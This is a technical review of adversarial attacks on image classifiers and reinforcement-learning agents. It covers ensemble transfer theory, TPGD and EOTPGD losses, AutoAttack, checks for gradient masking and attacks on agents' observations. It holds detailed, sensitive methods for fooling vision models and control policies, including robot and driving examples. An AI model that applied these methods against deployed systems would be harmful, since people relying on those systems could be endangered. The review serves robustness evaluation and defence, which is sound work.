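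The success rates in these benchmarks measure different things. Yu and colleagues started with images that all their surrogates labelled correctly, and counted only examples that had first fooled the surrogate. Wang and colleagues count every image that the target gets wrong, including those it got wrong before the attack. This difference matters most for the adversarially trained model, because such training usually lowers clean accuracy. In one case that Yu, Xia and colleagues cite, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 64%. Under Wang and colleagues' measure, a model like that would have a 36% "attack success rate" on unaltered images. Much of the 39.7% for the ten-step attack is therefore probably ordinary error, and the differences between attacks are more informative than the rates.

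Targeted attacks are less likely than untargeted ones to succeed by accident. Against the adversarially trained model, nearly all the targeted attacks in the benchmark produced the chosen label on less than 1% of images. The exception is OPS, at 45.2%, which is higher than its rate on any of the seven undefended targets. That figure conflicts with the benchmark's comment that all the targeted attacks had limited effect on defences, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

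### A theory of ensemble attacks

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turn the comparison with generalisation into a formal theory. They treat training a network as drawing its weights from a probability distribution. For an altered input x, L_P(x) is the average loss over all networks in that distribution, and L_E(x) is the average over the N surrogates. The attacker can maximise only L_E but wants L_P to be large. If x* is the allowed input with the highest L_P, the transferability error is:

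TE = L_P(x*) − L_P(x)

An error of zero means that no other input within the budget would transfer better on average, but the attack may still transfer poorly, because even x* may fool few models. Yao and colleagues also prove that TE is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E over all inputs, so the error is small when the ensemble represents the distribution well.

#### Vulnerability and diversity

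For a squared-error loss, the average loss splits exactly into two terms:

L_P(x) = (mean output − y)² + variance of the outputs

Yao and colleagues call the squared term "vulnerability" and the variance "diversity". The transferability error is L_P(x*) minus both terms, so raising either one while the other stays fixed reduces the error. They conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, but note that an attacker generally can't maximise both terms at once.

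The equation supports this advice less directly than it seems to. It describes how networks respond to one finished input, and more disagreement can mean that fewer of them fail. Suppose the correct label is +1 and a negative output is an error:

| Outputs of two networks | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss | Networks fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 2 |
| −2 and +1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 1 |

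The second input has the lower transferability error but fools only half as many networks.

Diversity also played a small role in the experiments. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks by combining six architectures, three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, which penalises large weights. They used these networks as surrogates to attack a larger one, ResNet-18, on three datasets. The attacks succeeded more often as the team added surrogates, up to 18 at once. But the variance was only about a tenth of the loss over the steps of the attack. On CIFAR-10, it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability as the number of surrogates varied. Diverse surrogates can still be useful, because the errors specific to each one cancel and leave a direction that more networks share. In the theory, that benefit appears mainly as higher vulnerability.

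#### The upper bound and its assumptions

The second main result limits the error with probability at least 1 − δ:

TE ≤ 4R + √( (18γβ²/N) · ln(2^(2+1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ) )

R measures the ensemble's complexity, which is how closely changing the input can make the surrogates' losses match random signs. β is the largest possible loss, and H measures how strongly the surrogates' weights depend on one another. The constant α can be any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1).

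For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that R shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N if the weights stay within fixed limits, and that smaller weights tighten the bound further. By this formula, it helps to use more surrogates, to make them less dependent on each other and, where the attack overfits, to use simpler networks. But using simpler networks can make it harder to reduce dependence, because they can differ from each other in fewer ways.

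The bound assumes that the surrogates and the target come from the same distribution, although Yao and colleagues discuss an extension to different distributions. This is a strong assumption when the surrogates are convolutional networks and the target is a transformer, or when only the target has had adversarial training. The theory also requires a Euclidean budget, a capped loss and surrogates that are not exact copies of one another. If two surrogates always had identical weights, H would generally be undefined and the bound would not apply.

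The bound is also too loose for planning an attack. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1, but at 95% confidence the square-root term alone stays above 1 until there are more than 90 surrogates, even if they are fully independent and γ takes its most favourable value. The theory gives reasons for adding varied models, but an attacker can't use it to work out how many are enough.

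### Whether TPGD's loss improves transfer

On images that the surrogate labels correctly and confidently, TPGD behaves much like PGD, so a large difference in transfer would be surprising there.

Qin and colleagues tested a KL loss in an unusual setting. Their surrogate had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, while the targets classified images from CIFAR-100, so the surrogate had no correct label to attack. The baseline attacks maximised the entropy of its output, which pushes all class probabilities towards being equal. They then repeated the attacks with KL divergence from the clean output. These are the average success rates on four targets, with a budget of 15/255:

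| Attack | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Input diversity | 51.5% | 51.6% |
| Momentum | 59.0% | 59.8% |
| Translation invariance with input diversity | 50.0% | 47.9% |

They conclude that KL divergence can't improve the PGD-based attacks. This is too strong, because plain PGD improved by 1.2 to 2.3 points on every target, although the combined translation and diversity attack got worse on every target. More importantly, they compared KL with entropy, so their results don't show whether KL transfers better than cross-entropy.

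The test is also weak evidence about TPGD because of its starting point. The attack as described begins at the clean image, where the KL gradient is exactly zero, so a single step should have changed nothing. A 60.8% success rate means that the code either moved the image first or followed rounding errors.

In the original TRADES experiments, attacks transferred better to adversarially trained networks when the surrogate was also adversarially trained, whichever of two methods had trained it. One target was a CIFAR-10 network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 85.49%. It kept 84.39% accuracy on examples made on an ordinary surrogate, but only 66.00% on examples made on a TRADES-trained one. Both sets of examples came from 20-step PGD, so the difference was due to the surrogate and is not evidence in TPGD's favour. When the roles were reversed, the TRADES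 network's accuracy was 87.60% with an ordinary surrogate and 70.14% with one trained by the older method.

A fair test of whether TPGD's examples transfer better than PGD's would change only the loss, keep the same surrogates, images, budget, number of steps and starting noise, and compare the results on several unseen targets. Until someone reports such a test, there is little reason to expect TPGD's examples to transfer better.

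### Matching the surrogate to a defended target

Two studies from late 2025 confirm on a larger scale that the way a surrogate is trained affects transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. Their main transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with both versions of each and a budget of 16/255. The attack used momentum and averaged gradients over 20 brightness levels between a black image and the input. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer.

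| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Against adversarially trained targets, changing the surrogate lowered accuracy by 35 points. Results are reliably comparable only within each column, because ordinary and adversarially trained targets start from different clean accuracies. The pattern also held between convolutional networks and transformers. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, which would mean that the shared part of their gradients is larger.

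Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models with smaller budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They also found that defended surrogates work better against defended targets, but the average advantage was much smaller. Even the least effective defended surrogate reduced accuracy by 4.61 points more than undefended ones on CIFAR-10, and by 1.71 points more on ImageNet. The difference could be far larger for individual attacks, where testing only with undefended surrogates understated the damage by a factor of up to 3.73.

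The studies disagree about which surrogates work better against undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found adversarially trained surrogates slightly better, whereas Fenaux and colleagues found undefended ones better by 25 points on ImageNet and 49 on CIFAR-10. Different perturbation budgets may explain part of the disagreement. Adversarially trained networks respond less to tiny changes, so an attack on one may need a budget of 16/255, rather than 4/255, to produce a pattern that fools other models. The studies also used different attacks and models, so only a test that varies the budget alone could show how much it matters.

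The benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides further evidence that the surrogate can matter more than the averaging. DRA, an attack that fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely, succeeded 70.8% of the time against the adversarially trained model, compared with 43.4% for the four-network ensemble and 60.9% for OPS.

A tester who doesn't know how the target was trained should therefore run the attack from both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates and report the results separately. They can choose the number of steps by testing the attack on a model that is neither a surrogate nor the target, much as developers use validation data to decide when to stop training. They should also save the altered images in a standard format before testing, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because a real target receives whole-number pixel values and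 rounding can weaken an attack.

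## Testing adversarially trained classifiers and recognising a failed attack

A tester who has the target's weights can attack the model directly, without a surrogate. Most adversarially trained classifiers are deterministic, so EOTPGD takes the same steps as PGD but uses more computation. If the tester adds random transformations, EOTPGD becomes a different attack, but it searches for images that still fool the classifier after those transformations, which is more than robust accuracy requires.

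TPGD can add to the test because its KL loss produces different steps where the clean prediction is uncertain. A tester who runs both attacks should count an image as robust only if both fail on it. Adding TPGD can then only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged.

### More steps or different attacks

The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES classifies 84.92% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 0.031, 20-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 56.61%, and 1,000-step PGD reduced it to 56.43%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the extra 980 steps caused only 18 more misclassifications. Four other attacks were weaker, leaving accuracy between 57.95% and 81.58%. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the network's true robust accuracy was about 56%.

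AutoAttack reduced it to 53.08%. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks and counted an image as robust only if all four failed:

- APGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found.
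- Targeted APGD takes 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, using a margin-type loss.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

On the TRADES network, targeted APGD alone reduced accuracy to 53.10%. Its nine runs take 900 steps in total, slightly fewer than the longest PGD attack, yet it fooled the network on 333 more images. PGD had largely converged by step 20, so further steps mostly searched the same region for the same kind of error. Targeting each wrong class in turn directs the search to regions that an untargeted attack may never reach.

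The other three attacks broke only two images that targeted APGD had missed, so using a variety of attacks hardly mattered on this network, though it matters more on others. This table adds three networks that Croce and Hein tested: one by Wang and Zhang (2019), one by Pang and colleagues (2020), and one by Xiao and colleagues (2020) that uses k-winners-take-all, a layer that keeps only its k largest values.

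| Robust accuracy | TRADES | Wang and Zhang | Pang and colleagues | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 56.43% | 58.6% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 55.28% | 59.09% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD | 53.10% | 33.61% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 53.45% | 31.19% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 59.43% | 64.22% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four | 53.08% | 29.35% | 0.00% | 18.50% |

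The strongest attack differs between the k-winners-take-all and TRADES networks, and nobody can be sure in advance which attack a new defence will resist. Attacks with similar scores can also break different images. On Wang and Zhang's network, the full set of attacks broke 184 images that FAB, the best single attack, had missed.

Cross-entropy can fail simply because a network is too confident. Suppose its logits are (200, 20, 10), with the correct class first. The correct label's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Dividing the logits by 100 gives (2, 0.2, 0.1), which leads to the same label but a usable gradient. The loss in targeted APGD avoids this problem by dividing one difference between logits by another. The untargeted version is:

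DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit. Both sets of logits above give −180/190 = −1.8/1.9 ≈ −0.95, so rescaling the logits can't make the gradient vanish.

Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 points in 13. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as proof of robustness.

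### AutoAttack for randomised models

For randomised models, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at every APGD step, much like EOTPGD with `eot_iter=20` and an adaptive step size. It runs untargeted APGD once with each of its two losses. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes, and stops after 1,000 iterations because each one takes more computation.

This version leaves out FAB, which returns images very close to the boundary between two labels. A slightly different random draw can move that boundary and undo the error.

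Croce and Hein averaged the results over five runs. For one adversarially trained network with a randomised defence, they measured a robust accuracy of 26.3%, compared with the 52.8% reported in the original paper. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than reported for all nine randomised cases they tested. Even with averaging, AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples, as the tests of Sitawarin and colleagues' defence showed.

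### RobustBench and newer evaluations

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard that now has more than 120 evaluations. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy for each defence, so a stronger attack can correct an AutoAttack result. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten RobustBench CIFAR-10 networks in its tests. Their robust accuracies range from 43.21% to 70.69% at ε = 8/255, so the TRADES network is now well behind the best.

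Papers don't always run the full test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses 40 steps instead of 100 and tests 2,500 images, a quarter of the full set. Its accuracies are about 0.5 percentage points above the leaderboard's. Sampling error on that many images is nearly 1 point, so the difference could come from the weaker attack, the choice of images or both. A half-point lead over a leaderboard entry doesn't show that a model is more robust unless both models had the same test.

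Researchers have also recently questioned the use of a single ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change that fools each model on each image, so one set of results gives robust accuracy at every budget. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking as the budget varied. However, they found only one pair of models whose L∞ curves crossed above the usual budget, so the ranking is more stable there than the overall changes suggest. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, using a short attack to identify models likely to weaken as the budget grows.

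AutoAttack also doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which compares each attack with the best result that any tested attack found on the same model. Scionis and colleagues use this measure to choose sets of attacks for a fixed amount of computation. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, their set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 new models under L∞, usually by a few tenths of a point. They had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from about ten perturbation budgets, which could explain some of this small gap. The new method finds few errors that AutoAttack misses, so its main advantage for L∞ testing is the full curve. Comparing attacks with one another cannot reveal an error that all of them missed.

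### Testing a model with its own training attack

TRADES trains a network to resist TPGD, so high accuracy under TPGD may show only that the network met its training objective. It can do that by making the attack fail.

Li, Liang and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained small residual networks with ten-step TPGD at ε = 8/255, mostly on CIFAR-100. They used ten-step PGD on validation images to choose the best version from each run, then tested it with AutoAttack. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds gave these results:

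| | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is about half as robust as the other, but it has higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD, so a developer using only those figures would choose it. Even the individual gradient attacks in AutoAttack left its accuracy at around 19%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, caused most of the remaining drop.

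How often this happened depended heavily on β, the weight on the stability term (1/λ in the TRADES formula). Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, all 30 runs with β = 1 were unstable, whatever the batch size, but only one of 30 was with β = 6. At β = 3, ten of ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven of ten with 256 and none of ten with 512. Higher learning rates also made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs was unstable. The released TRADES network used CIFAR-10 and a β of 6, so its 3-point overestimate is probably due to ordinary attack weakness rather than this failure.

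Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the network overfitting to TPGD. In some unstable epochs, it classified TPGD's altered training images more accurately than the clean ones, which shouldn't happen if the attack is working. Gradients from the KL term also spiked when the instability began, while those from the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove that a different training attack would have prevented the problem.

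#### Detecting and correcting the problem

To detect the problem, they used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the current gradient stayed the same:

FOSC = ε · ‖∇L‖₁ − (x' − x) · ∇L

Suppose ε is 0.03, the gradient is (2, −1), and the attack has raised both input values by 0.03. The first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.03, so FOSC is 0.06. The attack should have lowered the second value by 0.03, which would have made FOSC zero. A high FOSC therefore means that the attack has stopped at a point where it could still improve by following the gradient.

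The remedy is to calculate FOSC after every epoch. If FOSC exceeds a threshold, training adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The developer also never selects the affected version of the network. The noise causes large weight updates that seem to push the network out of the jagged region. In unstable runs, PGD accuracy averaged 27.63% and AutoAttack accuracy averaged 12.92%. With the remedy and the same seeds, they averaged 24.50% and 19.99%, almost the same as in regular runs.

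A tester can calculate FOSC on a finished model too, but a low value doesn't always mean the attack worked. FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so an overconfident network can have a FOSC of zero even though PGD makes no progress. FOSC also depends on the scale of the gradients, so a fixed threshold, such as the 0.1 that *Auto-ART* uses, is hard to apply to every model.

### Checks for gradient masking

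Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack's gradients are misleading. The table lists them along with a check of the loss curve. All comparisons should use the same images and budget.

| Check | Result with a working attack | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many, with full access to the model | Many steps break at least as many images | The longer search is stuck or has a bad step size |
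| Compare transfer or query attacks with white-box PGD | PGD breaks more images | The model's own gradients are misleading |
| Raise ε in stages to a very large value | Success keeps rising and reaches 100% | The attack isn't finding errors that must exist |
| Try 100,000 or more random points within the budget | Random search finds no errors that PGD missed | The gradient search misses nearby errors |
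| Plot the loss at each step | The loss rises, then levels off | The gradient is zero, noisy or wrongly calculated |

The large-ε check is especially useful because the tester knows that the attack should succeed on every image. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, ε = 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other, including one that the model labels differently. If PGD still fails on some images, the attack is at fault. An attack can pass at ε = 1 and still be weak at 8/255, so the tester should look at the whole curve of accuracy against ε.

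The one-step comparison is valid only for white-box attacks. A one-step attack often transfers to other models better than a ten-step attack, as the earlier transfer tests showed, and this does not indicate gradient masking.

A rising loss shows the attack is making progress, but the shape of the loss curve is a poor guide to how robust the model is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first error distinguished them better.

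Passing all the checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong, as Popovic and colleagues warn in their title. The published results for the released TRADES network show none of the signs of a failed attack. Square Attack and transferred examples were weaker than PGD, yet PGD missed more than 300 errors. The checks catch only large failures, so finding smaller ones requires a stronger attack.

### k-winners-take-all

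Black-box Square Attack clearly beat the gradient attacks on the k-winners-take-all network. It reduced accuracy to 20.44%, 12 points lower than the best gradient attack did, while FAB found no adversarial examples.

A failing attack can also show up in the loss curve. In SecML-Torch's five-image example, the loss did not improve consistently over 100 steps of PGD. Keeping the best point found still helped, so on a deterministic model a tester should check for errors at every step, not just the last.

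AutoAttack's 18.50% was probably too high, since Tramèr and colleagues' averaged attack on this defence succeeded on every image. Once the checks show masking, a tester needs an attack designed for the defence, because a standard set of attacks may find only some of the errors.

### Do less stable gradients make a model robust?

Zou, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026) that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning resisted PGD much better than ordinary ones. During training, the network picked a label, at random half the time, and received a reward if the label was right. Testing used the network's predictions without this randomness.

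On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD with a Euclidean budget of 7, which is 14 times the usual 0.5. An ordinary network kept 5.00% under the same attack, and its accuracy on clean images was only about 2 points higher.

The gradients differed between the two networks as expected. On the ordinary network, successive attack gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the steps built on one another. On the reinforcement-learning network, the similarity was about −0.2, so PGD kept partly reversing its own progress. The gradients there were also much smaller.

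These measurements explain why PGD performed poorly, but two of the checks show that it missed errors that existed. Examples made on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%, while PGD run directly on the reinforcement-learning network left it at 48.84% in the same test. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 3.5 reduced accuracy only from 71.17% to 65.52%.

Zou and colleagues' own L∞ results make the point more strongly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by up to 16/255 gives a Euclidean change of at most √3,072 × 16/255 ≈ 3.48. Every image allowed under that L∞ budget is therefore also allowed under a Euclidean budget of 3.5:

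| Reinforcement-learning network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Euclidean PGD, budget 3.5 | 65.52% |
| L∞ PGD, budget 16/255 | 4.18% |

If both tests used the same trained network, its robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 3.5 is at most 4.18%, and Euclidean PGD overestimated it by more than 61 percentage points. Euclidean PGD also overestimated the ordinary network's robust accuracy, giving 14.26% where L∞ PGD reduced it to 0.29%.

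The attack also failed on larger ordinary networks. An undefended residual network kept 46.08% accuracy at a budget of 7, and a pretrained version kept 67.61%. A failed attack is a more likely explanation than the smoother representations in deeper networks that Zou and colleagues propose. Adversarial training appeared to make the first network less robust, lowering its accuracy to 28.47%. The cross-entropy gradient may have been rounded to zero, which could be tested by rescaling the logits or using the DLR loss.

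Reinforcement learning on its own therefore made adversarial examples harder to find without making the network much more robust. Zou and colleagues agree that these examples still exist, but see a practical benefit in defeating the most common attack. That benefit is small if an attacker can get around the defence by using the sign of the gradient or by reusing adversarial examples made on an ordinary network.

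The evidence for combining reinforcement learning with TRADES-style training is better. Under L∞ PGD at 8/255, the combined network kept 38.49% accuracy, compared with 25.08% for TRADES-style training alone. It also did better against transferred examples and under AutoAttack, where it kept 32.41% accuracy compared with 19.55%. But the published AutoAttack figures appear to be cumulative, and if they are, the combined network still had 35.4% accuracy before Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, broke another 3% of the images. On the released TRADES network, Square Attack added almost nothing to the gradient attacks. Some of the combined network's lead may therefore still come from gradient masking.

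## Adapting the attacks to reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent makes a long series of choices with no list of correct ones to compare them to, unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image and is tested against known labels. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera frame or a set of sensor readings. Its policy turns the observation into an action, usually by computing a probability distribution over actions and sampling from it. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. A complete run is called an episode, and the agent is trained to earn a high total reward over it.

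### Changing what the agent observes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one behind TRADES, set out the usual threat model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The attacker replaces the true state s with an altered observation ŝ, within the budget. The agent chooses its action from π(·|ŝ), its distribution over actions given ŝ, but the environment responds to that action from the true state s. For example, shifting a car's GPS reading does not move the car, but it may make the car steer into a wall. Any lost reward therefore comes from a poor action, as *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) points out.

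This can be enough to ruin an optimal policy. In a three-state, two-action example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker can make any state look like any other. Without an attack, the best policy has a value of 100 from every state. Under the worst attack, its value falls to 0 because the attacker can make it choose the wrong action every time. A policy that ignores its observations and picks actions at random has a value of 50 in both cases.

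The attacker wants to lower the episode's total reward but can't compute its gradient, because the reward depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions. *CIVA* therefore restricts attackers to losses computed from the agent's own networks. Attackers also can't use future observations and must finish changing each observation before the next step. An attack that computes ten gradients per observation needs 10,000 over a 1,000-step episode, or 200,000 if it averages 20 samples for each gradient.

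### What replaces the label

When attacking an agent, PGD and EOTPGD usually replace the label with the clean action, which is the one the agent would have chosen without the attack. If the agent has a fixed list of actions, this works much as it does for a classifier. Zhang and colleagues attack a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They treat the estimates as logits and the clean action as the label, and PGD then raises the cross-entropy loss until another action has the highest estimate.

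Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, have no classes, so the usual loss is the squared difference between the clean and altered actions. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes an attack on a robot policy. The attack uses this loss and reruns PGD at every time step.

If the policy is deterministic, squared error has zero gradient at the clean observation, so PGD needs a noisy start, as TPGD does. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by picking a random target near the clean action and moving the agent's action towards it.

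TPGD compares the whole clean action distribution with the altered one. It needs no change for a policy with discrete actions, because the softmax output is already a distribution. For a policy with continuous actions, the tester has to replace the library's loss with the KL divergence for the policy's distribution, which is usually Gaussian.

None of these losses depends on whether the clean action was any good. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tries to bring that in without using a separate estimate of future reward. The attack maximises

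−sum over actions a of π(a|ŝ) · log π(a|s)

This loss rises when probability moves to actions that have low probability under the clean policy. If the clean probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, moving all the probability to the third action gives a loss of 2.30, compared with 1.61 for the second. Wang proves that maximising this loss also minimises the expected value of the action if the policy is optimal and its probabilities follow a softmax of the action values. A trained policy may not meet that condition, because training can leave the worse of two bad, low-probability actions with the higher probability.

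### Maximal action difference

Zhang and colleagues also introduced the maximal-action-difference attack (MAD), which looks for the allowed observation that maximises

KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

This is TPGD's objective, with the arguments in the same order. The two attacks differ only in how they search. TPGD adds a little noise to the input once at the start, while MAD starts from the clean observation and adds noise to the gradient at every step before taking its sign. The gradient is zero at the clean observation, so MAD's first step moves every value up or down at random, whereas TPGD's first step already follows directions that affect the output. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the same KL objective and noisy search, but stops early once the observation and the estimated action value have almost stopped changing.

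The name MAD now also covers other versions of the attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MAD as using PGD to maximise the distance between the clean and altered actions. Papers that report MAD results should therefore state which loss they used.

The theoretical case for MAD rests on a bound. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst attack can lower a policy's value by at most

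2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward) · (largest total variation distance)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and the largest reward means the largest in absolute value. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence everywhere guarantees a small loss.

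With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant in the guarantee is 19,802, but no policy's value can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the total variation distance stays below about 0.005. An attacker would also need a large divergence to cause a large loss, which the bound doesn't imply. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) constructs a case in which the observation that changes the policy most isn't the most harmful.

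The difference can be large. Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three simulated walking and hopping tasks. They compared MAD with Robust Sarsa, an attack that first learns to estimate the value of each action and then steers the agent towards low-value ones. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
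|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, MAD did no better than random noise, yet the agent was easy to defeat. A tester who ran only TPGD or MAD could have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

Zhang and colleagues' robust training penalises a quantity closely related to the one TPGD maximises. For PPO, they penalise the largest KL divergence within the budget, assuming that the policy's variance doesn't depend on the observation. For DDPG, whose actions are deterministic, they penalise the distance between the actions chosen for the clean and altered observations. They estimate the maximum either with MAD's noisy search or with convex relaxation, which gives an upper limit on how far the output can move. Testing such an agent with TPGD therefore has the same weakness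 as testing a TRADES classifier with it.

### How the variants are related for a Gaussian policy

Many continuous policies output a mean action μ and sample the actual action from a Gaussian centered on it. If the variance σ² is fixed, several of the attacks are nearly the same. The derivation below uses standard formulas and is not a published result about TPGD and EOTPGD.

Let μ be the clean mean, μ' the altered mean and Δμ = μ' − μ. The KL divergence is

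KL = ‖Δμ‖² / 2σ²

The Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap and which Duan and colleagues maximise in their own attack, DAPGD, is

BD = ‖Δμ‖² / 8σ²

One loss is always four times the other, so their gradients have the same signs. Sign-step attacks on the two losses therefore produce the same observations, apart from rounding, if they use the same starting point, step size and budget. This also holds if each action has its own fixed variance, although the result then differs from plain squared error, which weights all actions equally.

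#### Squared error between sampled actions

Suppose an attack instead draws a clean action a = μ + σz and an altered action a' = μ' + σz', where z and z' are independent standard Gaussian noise. If J is the matrix of slopes of μ' with respect to the observation, the gradient of ‖a' − a‖² is

2Jᵀ(Δμ + σ(z' − z))

The noise averages to zero, leaving 2JᵀΔμ, which points in the same direction as the KL gradient, JᵀΔμ/σ². EOTPGD with fresh draws of both actions therefore approaches TPGD as the number of samples grows.

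TPGD needs one gradient to find this direction, while EOTPGD may need many. After averaging m samples, the noise in each action has a standard deviation of σ√(2/m). With one action, a wrong sign in the averaged difference reverses the entire step, so errors in different sensor values can't cancel. The table shows how often EOTPGD steps in the same direction as TPGD for a single action with σ = 0.5.

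| Samples averaged | Noise in the difference | Same direction, mean moved by 0.1 | Same direction, mean moved by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 56% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 67% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 84% | Over 99.9% |

The attack's steps have no consistent direction at first, but they become more consistent as the mean moves away from its clean value. With a small budget, the attack may not reach that point.

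A similar link holds for discrete actions. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits is p' − y, where y is the label. If y is freshly sampled from the clean policy, this gradient averages to p' − p, which is TPGD's gradient. The link does not hold if y is always the most likely clean action.

#### A clean action sampled once

The result changes if the attack draws the clean action once and keeps it. Averaging over new altered actions then gives

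2Jᵀ(Δμ − σz) = 2Jᵀ(μ' − a)

The term σz is the same in every sample and at every step, so averaging does not remove it. The attack pushes the mean away from the single sampled action.

Suppose a single action has a clean mean of 0 and σ = 0.5, and the budget lets the attacker move the mean anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6. TPGD's best choice is 0.6, where the KL divergence is 0.72. If the attack instead maximizes squared error from a kept clean action of 0.3, the error is 0.25 at −0.2 and 0.09 at 0.6. Even a perfect search would therefore choose −0.2, where the KL divergence is only 0.08.

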